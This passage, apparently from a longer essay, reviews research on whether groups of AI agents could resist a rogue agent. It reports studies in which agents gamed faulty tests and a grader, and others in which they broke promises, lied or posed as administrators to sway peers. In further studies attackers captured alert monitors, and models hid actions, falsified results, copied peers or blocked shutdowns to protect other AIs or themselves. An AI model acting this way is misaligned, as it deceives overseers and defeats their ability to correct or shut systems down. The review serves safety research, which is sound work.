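| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Stronger monitoring instructions helped against the Disruptor but reduced honest teams' output by 37.5%. The agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. By these figures, the stronger instructions are worthwhile only if more than about 59% of teams contain a Disruptor. If only 1 team in 100 contained one, the instructions would do far more harm than good.

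The culprit in this game was no more capable than its teammates, who could not remove it or change its behaviour. D would probably be harder to identify, though A, B and C would have more ways to respond. The Disruptor is the most worrying precedent, because a capable defector would have good reason to cause damage that appears far from its source.

### Honest agents that follow the crowd

A coalition can also misjudge an accusation because its honest members defer to one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this tendency in nine language models. In groups of up to 50 copies, they repeatedly told one agent what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. They used 100 pairs of opinions. Let *m* be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold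 the second. The chance that an agent chooses the first was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, *h* is their own leaning, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. But once nearly everyone holds the second opinion, the formula predicts that the group can stay there, with more than 96% holding it even though each agent leans slightly toward the first.

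Outsiders can push a group into such a state. In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On another question, where the agents' own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The opinions concerned topics such as energy and gender, so "misalignment" here means only that a group settled on something it would not have chosen from an even start.

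Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used a task closer to containment. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B monitored security alerts and chose whether to pass each one to a human or dismiss it. They met in pairs and remembered their last five meetings. The experimenters then replaced some of them with agents that always voted to dismiss. On a borderline alert, the honest agents' average chance of dismissing it was 61% with two such agents, 66% with four and 68% with five. The experimenters had predicted each figure to within one percentage point, using only the group's behaviour before the attack. A network's owners could therefore predict how easily their agents would be swayed.

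A group counted as *captured* when at least 75% of its honest members chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. Letting honest agents see one another's reasons weakened the attackers' influence and delayed capture, but didn't reliably prevent it. Even after 30 rounds of pressure, average behaviour returned to near its original level once the attackers left, though some groups later crossed the capture threshold again.

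The two studies disagree about whether the damage lasts, and the steepness of the agents' response may explain why. In Magistrali and Shani's fitted model, a rise of 10 points in the rate of dismissal leads honest agents to raise their own rate by at most about 9 points, so a disturbance gradually dies out. With a steeper response, a disturbance can reinforce itself, and the estimate's margin of error includes both possibilities. Magistrali and Shani's instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, which probably exaggerates how readily monitors would give way.

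Testing agents one at a time won't reveal these effects. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that had to agree on one of two words. For one pair of words, Llama agents preferred the first when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second.

Whether a model adopts its peers' wrong answer also depends on who the peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven supposed peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabeled, 16.4% when the peers were labeled as the model's own family, and 6.9% when they were labeled as another family. The increase for the model's own family could be due to chance, but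 the decrease for another family is unlikely to be. The study is therefore better evidence that models distrust other families than that they place extra trust in their own.

Adding an eighth peer that gave the right answer didn't always help. Across several ways of defining groups, the models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, but 21.4% of the time when an outsider contradicted it. So if D deceives several copies of one company's agent, a correct warning from another company's agent might make them more likely to stick with their mistake. This weakens the case for varied coalitions only somewhat, because agents that do serious work usually reason before answering. When the models did so, they followed unlabelled majorities half as often, and most of the group effects disappeared.

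### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent that passed every check when it joined the coalition may not stay trustworthy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

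In the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect was smaller in other models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

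Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat may act as permission, and that other agents can also learn a working method from the record. The second would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread faster in a simulation described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the trick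 had spread through their shared library, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

D might therefore turn the other agents one at a time, without bribes or threats, if they see it break a rule and succeed. The analogy has limits, since gaming a faulty test is a much smaller step than helping to seize a network. An earlier accepted cheat also made little difference when a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

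Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings, which held it to 12% in the networks instead of 30%. Early warnings worked much better. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the system had not yet judged, but 82% copied one it had already accepted. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

This conflicts with the advice to wait for more evidence before punishing anyone. A second independent test may take time, and by then the cheat may have spread. But the warnings that worked in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule. An agent can give that kind of warning as soon as it notices a breach, before it knows whom to accuse.

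## Whether present AI agents resist a defector

A warning about D helps only if the agents that hear it act. In theory, the coalition needs agents that will accept a loss to punish, choose the right target, stand up to a stronger agent, and disable another AI if containment requires it. Researchers have tested language models for each of these dispositions, mostly one at a time. In most of the tests, the agents had no principal and no instructions about enforcing rules, so the results show what models do by default. A principal could tell its agent to act differently. The tested models are also older than the strongest now in use, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

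### Paying to punish

People often pay to fine free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would do the same. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. A group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each member of a full group earned more by contributing nothing.

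Before contributing, each agent chose to join either a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or, after seeing the contributions, spend on rewarding or fining one another. Each token spent gave either a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

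Some models cooperated about as much as people do. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, and it chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time. But the models rewarded more often than they punished. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model exceeded 0.88, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

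This is partly because some models had few offenders to punish. In groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama or DeepSeek-V3, no agent ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Rewards also leave the group's total unchanged, since one member gains what the other gives up, whereas each token spent on a fine leaves the group 4 tokens poorer. But a lack of offenders doesn't explain the behavior of o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (one that developers train to work through a problem before answering). About half of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, yet it gave only 8 punishments for every 100 rewards. Under the game's rules, a member of a full group gained about 15 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, so a single punisher could have wiped out that gain by spending six tokens on fines.

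Another reasoning model, o1-mini, mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. Their evidence that it reduces cooperation is mixed. On its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, and they ran o1-preview and o3-mini's highest setting only once each.

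A preference for giving rewards is of little use against D, which can steal more than the others would offer it to behave. But rewards might help to build the coalition. If A, B and C rewarded any agent that joined the fight, this selective incentive could bring in E.

### Punishing the wrong agent

Agents that choose to join a group with sanctions may be the ones that would have contributed anyway, so high contributions in such a group don't show that the sanctions caused them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, avoided this problem by running the same game with and without punishment and not letting the agents choose between the two versions. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. In the version with punishment, an agent could give up 1 token to take 3 from another member.

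The agents ran on six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table compares them with people in earlier experiments. A positive number in the last column means the agents punished generous members more than stingy ones.

| Players | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed |
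|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of every model. Three of the six models also punished the wrong agents.

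These models hardly adjust to what happens during a game, which explains the fall in contributions better than bad targeting does. People's contributions usually decline from round to round unless someone punishes free riders, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. Teo argues that a model recognises the kind of game it is in, picks a level of contribution to match, and keeps to it. If so, fines can't deter it. Fining generous members does give everyone a reason to contribute less, but the 3B model's contributions fell the most although its punishments followed no pattern, and the 32B model punished low contributors, as it should, without any benefit. The models also had less room to improve than people did. The 7B model, for example, contributed slightly more without punishment than people did with it.

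People who fine generous members are often taking revenge on someone who fined them. Teo found no sign of this in the models, whose punishments in one round were almost unrelated to those they had received in the previous round. Calling the fine a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" made no consistent difference either. However, the targeting figures changed substantially with the wording, and Teo presents them as a secondary result that needs replication. The software that read the agents' answers also recorded unreadable ones as zero, so the agents may have punished more than the figures show.

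Together, the two experiments suggest that models which cooperate do so out of habit, and that enforcement adds little. Habitual cooperation works among agents that share the habit but doesn't help against D, which lacks it. Stronger models may respond better to punishment. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. None of the Qwen models did this reliably. An agent that realizes nobody can punish it after the last round should also realize that others can punish it before then. Whether it would punish others is a separate question, and the answer may differ between models, since Affonso found a forty-eight-fold range in cooperation.

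### Living under a stronger agent

In both of those experiments all the agents had equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent in each group of four an advantage. The group shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In every round each agent took some money, and what remained then doubled, up to a limit of $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed for good. There were four versions:

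- **Equals.** All four agents move at once, and each can take up to $30.
- **Boss.** One agent moves last, after seeing what the others took.
- **King.** The last agent can also take everything that is left.
- **Lying king.** The king also announces the size of the pool to the others, and can lie about it.

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs each, for six of the eleven models.

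| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Lying king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, survival fell by 35% under a boss, 73% under a king and 87% under a lying king. How much the leader took explained most of the differences between models. The GPT-4o-mini king typically took about 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round.

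All four agents in a group ran on the same model, so the experiment mainly tests what a model does with power. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run as a boss but in none as a king. Good behaviour among equals is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it is the strongest. A and B would want to know how C will behave in that position after the three have dealt with D.

The experiment provides much less evidence about resistance, because the weaker agents could not talk, punish or form a coalition. If a boss took $30 every round, the other three could keep the pool full only by taking about $9 each, which amounts to giving in. If a king took everything, they could not save the pool. In a separate test, o4-mini detected every false announcement about the pool, yet its pool collapsed in every run with a lying king. The leader's strength also came entirely from the rules and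 was known to everyone, whereas D's would come from abilities that the others might not recognise until too late.

### Strong players in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, unlike in Borah's game, weak players can negotiate and attack a stronger player together. The agents in DeepMind's earlier experiments used formal contracts, but in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had ordinary language models play in plain language. In the main test, the model under study played France for 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much weaker model.

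Kimi-K2, one of the two best players, dominated these opponents and sent them aggressive messages, but it was much more restrained against stronger models. The researchers measured aggression from the tone of its messages, so although this restraint looks like giving way to the strong, it doesn't show that Kimi-K2 surrendered territory or joined the stronger side. A weak player may also have good reason to be polite to a strong one while it looks for allies.

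Relations between players usually worsened as one of them grew, as the theory of balancing predicts, but o3 typically built a large army and stayed on good terms with the others. A defector that could do the same might never provoke a coalition. Staying on good terms may also have restrained o3. When Duffy and colleagues ran the games without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on their scale, compared with 0.65 when the players could negotiate, a difference that could be due to chance.

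The figures on promises are more worrying for A, B and C. Each of four models broke between 35% and 51% of its promises across eight games. The models kept most promises to stay neutral or not to attack, but broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, the kind a coalition against D depends on. Some of these failures were probably mistakes, because the models often got support orders wrong and the AI judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. An ally that fails by mistake is no more useful in an attack than one that betrays the others, although better models should make fewer mistakes.

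Duffy and colleagues also tested something close to containment. All the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy seldom worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and messages disguised as an administrator's orders succeeded 31% of the time. If those rates applied independently to A, B and C, D would sway at least one of them 30% of the time by lying and 67% of the time with fake orders. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because any improvement on "enemy" counted as success and the model Turkey had to persuade was always Mistral-Small, far from the strongest available.

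### Whom agents vote to exclude

A network might let its agents vote to shut one of them out. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, studied such votes in 999 games based on the television show *Survivor* and played by 49 models. In each game, seven players with anonymous names talk in private pairs, address the group and vote one player out, repeating this until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner.

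GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when an average player would win 14%. Its rivals had five chances per game to vote it out, and more than enough votes to do so. They may not have known which player was the strongest. Strength in this game is also largely persuasion, and players are unlikely to vote against someone who has persuaded them. If D's main strength is persuasion, a vote may be a poor way to contain it.

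The players usually justified their votes by citing other players' conduct, such as evasiveness or inconsistency. The one game that Murphy reproduces at length shows how this can go wrong. In the third round, a player pointed out that two others were using nearly identical phrases and accused them of working together. One of the two had just told everyone that they had agreed on a common standard for voting. Three of the five remaining players, including both accused, then voted the accuser out, citing the accusation as a reason. One of the accused went on to win. One game can't establish how common this is, and the players had nothing real at stake, but D could defend itself against a correct warning in the same way.

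In the final vote, models were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist from their own company. The preference was strongest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points, and there was no clear effect for Anthropic's. The players couldn't see which company had made each finalist, so perhaps models from the same company write or judge alike and so find each other convincing.

Visible labels have a much larger effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models. The groups played two games, one in which they had to elect a leader and another in which they had to keep removing members, each by a two-thirds vote, until only a few were left. No agent had misbehaved. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, so no agent gained by protecting its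 own family.

Del Giudice and colleagues measured how closely the factions that formed matched the families, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. In the removal game, the match was at most 0.08 when the agents couldn't see one another's families and between 0.55 and 0.76 when they could. When the experimenters shuffled the family labels, the factions followed the false labels almost as closely. Even labels such as "teal" and "coral" produced factions.

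These factions made agreement harder. Averaged over the games, labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%. Groups of 12 succeeded 39% less often in the removal game when they could see true labels. With 25 agents, no group with labels finished that game in time, and only 8 of 100 groups without labels did. A large coalition may therefore struggle to agree on an exclusion even without labels.

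The agents may have relied on labels because they had no conduct to judge and little other information. Evidence that D had broken into a server might outweigh the labels. But labels also produced factions when the agents answered science questions with a right answer, and those groups were about 10% less likely to get it right. All the models were fairly small, so stronger ones might give labels less weight.

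Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents while the system that manages the agents keeps a record of the families. Identities can still be verified, since B can check that a message came from A without learning which company built A. If family labels stay visible, D could gain protection by displaying the largest faction's label.

Agents can also organise themselves well when nobody has designed the group. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents coordinated on a shared message board and took on roles that nobody had given them. That is far more coordination than A, B and C would need to defend against a defector, but it arose during a break-in.

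### Willingness to act against another AI

Agents that can agree to exclude D may still be reluctant to shut it down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Dawn Song's team at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested eight models on tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI being shut down. The models had information about their past dealings with this peer but no instructions to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it, for example by reporting false results, interfering with the shutdown or copying the peer to another server.

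The rates varied by model and situation. In the most extreme cases reported by Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal is a much smaller problem for a coalition than pretended cooperation. If C refuses to act against D, A and B can look for someone else, but if C only pretends to act, they may attack believing that C has done its part.

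Why the models did this matters for containment. One possibility is solidarity, either with AIs in general or with a partner. The models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote in its reasoning that its own survival was important for the peer's sake. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when it had a peer and 1% when it didn't. If the cause is solidarity with AIs in general, A might shield D because D is an AI. A bond between partners would be less harmful and might even help hold A, B and C together, but it might also lead A to shield D if D had been a good partner before defecting.

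Alternatively, safety training may have taught the models to avoid harm, and they may be applying the lesson too broadly. This fits Claude Haiku's objections and would explain why the models protected even peers that had treated them badly. It explains less well why most of the models hid what they were doing. Replacing the peer AI with a human employee who is about to lose a job would help test this explanation, but Song told Kahn that the team had not yet tried it. If models protected employees just as often, there would be little reason to think they are especially loyal to other AIs.

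The behaviour could also be an artefact of the scenario. The experiments were set in a fictional AI company, and the models may have been playing a part or repeating patterns from stories in their training data. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind had earlier traced models' attempts to save *themselves* largely to prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal, and that the behaviour almost vanished without such language. But Song says her team's prompts contained none. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied its peers when the team ran it in software that companies use for agents, although the situation was still invented.

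These explanations lead to different predictions about how agents would treat D, and the experiments can't separate them because the peer had not attacked anyone. An agent that feels solidarity with other AIs might protect D despite its break-ins. An agent that wants to prevent harm should be more willing to stop D than to shut down a harmless peer that performed badly. An agent playing a part might cast itself as the hero who defeats the rogue AI.

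A, B and C could rely less on these motives by leaving the last step to a small, separate program that can make a commitment checkable. But the program would still depend on honest reports from the three agents, and false reports were one way the models protected their peers.
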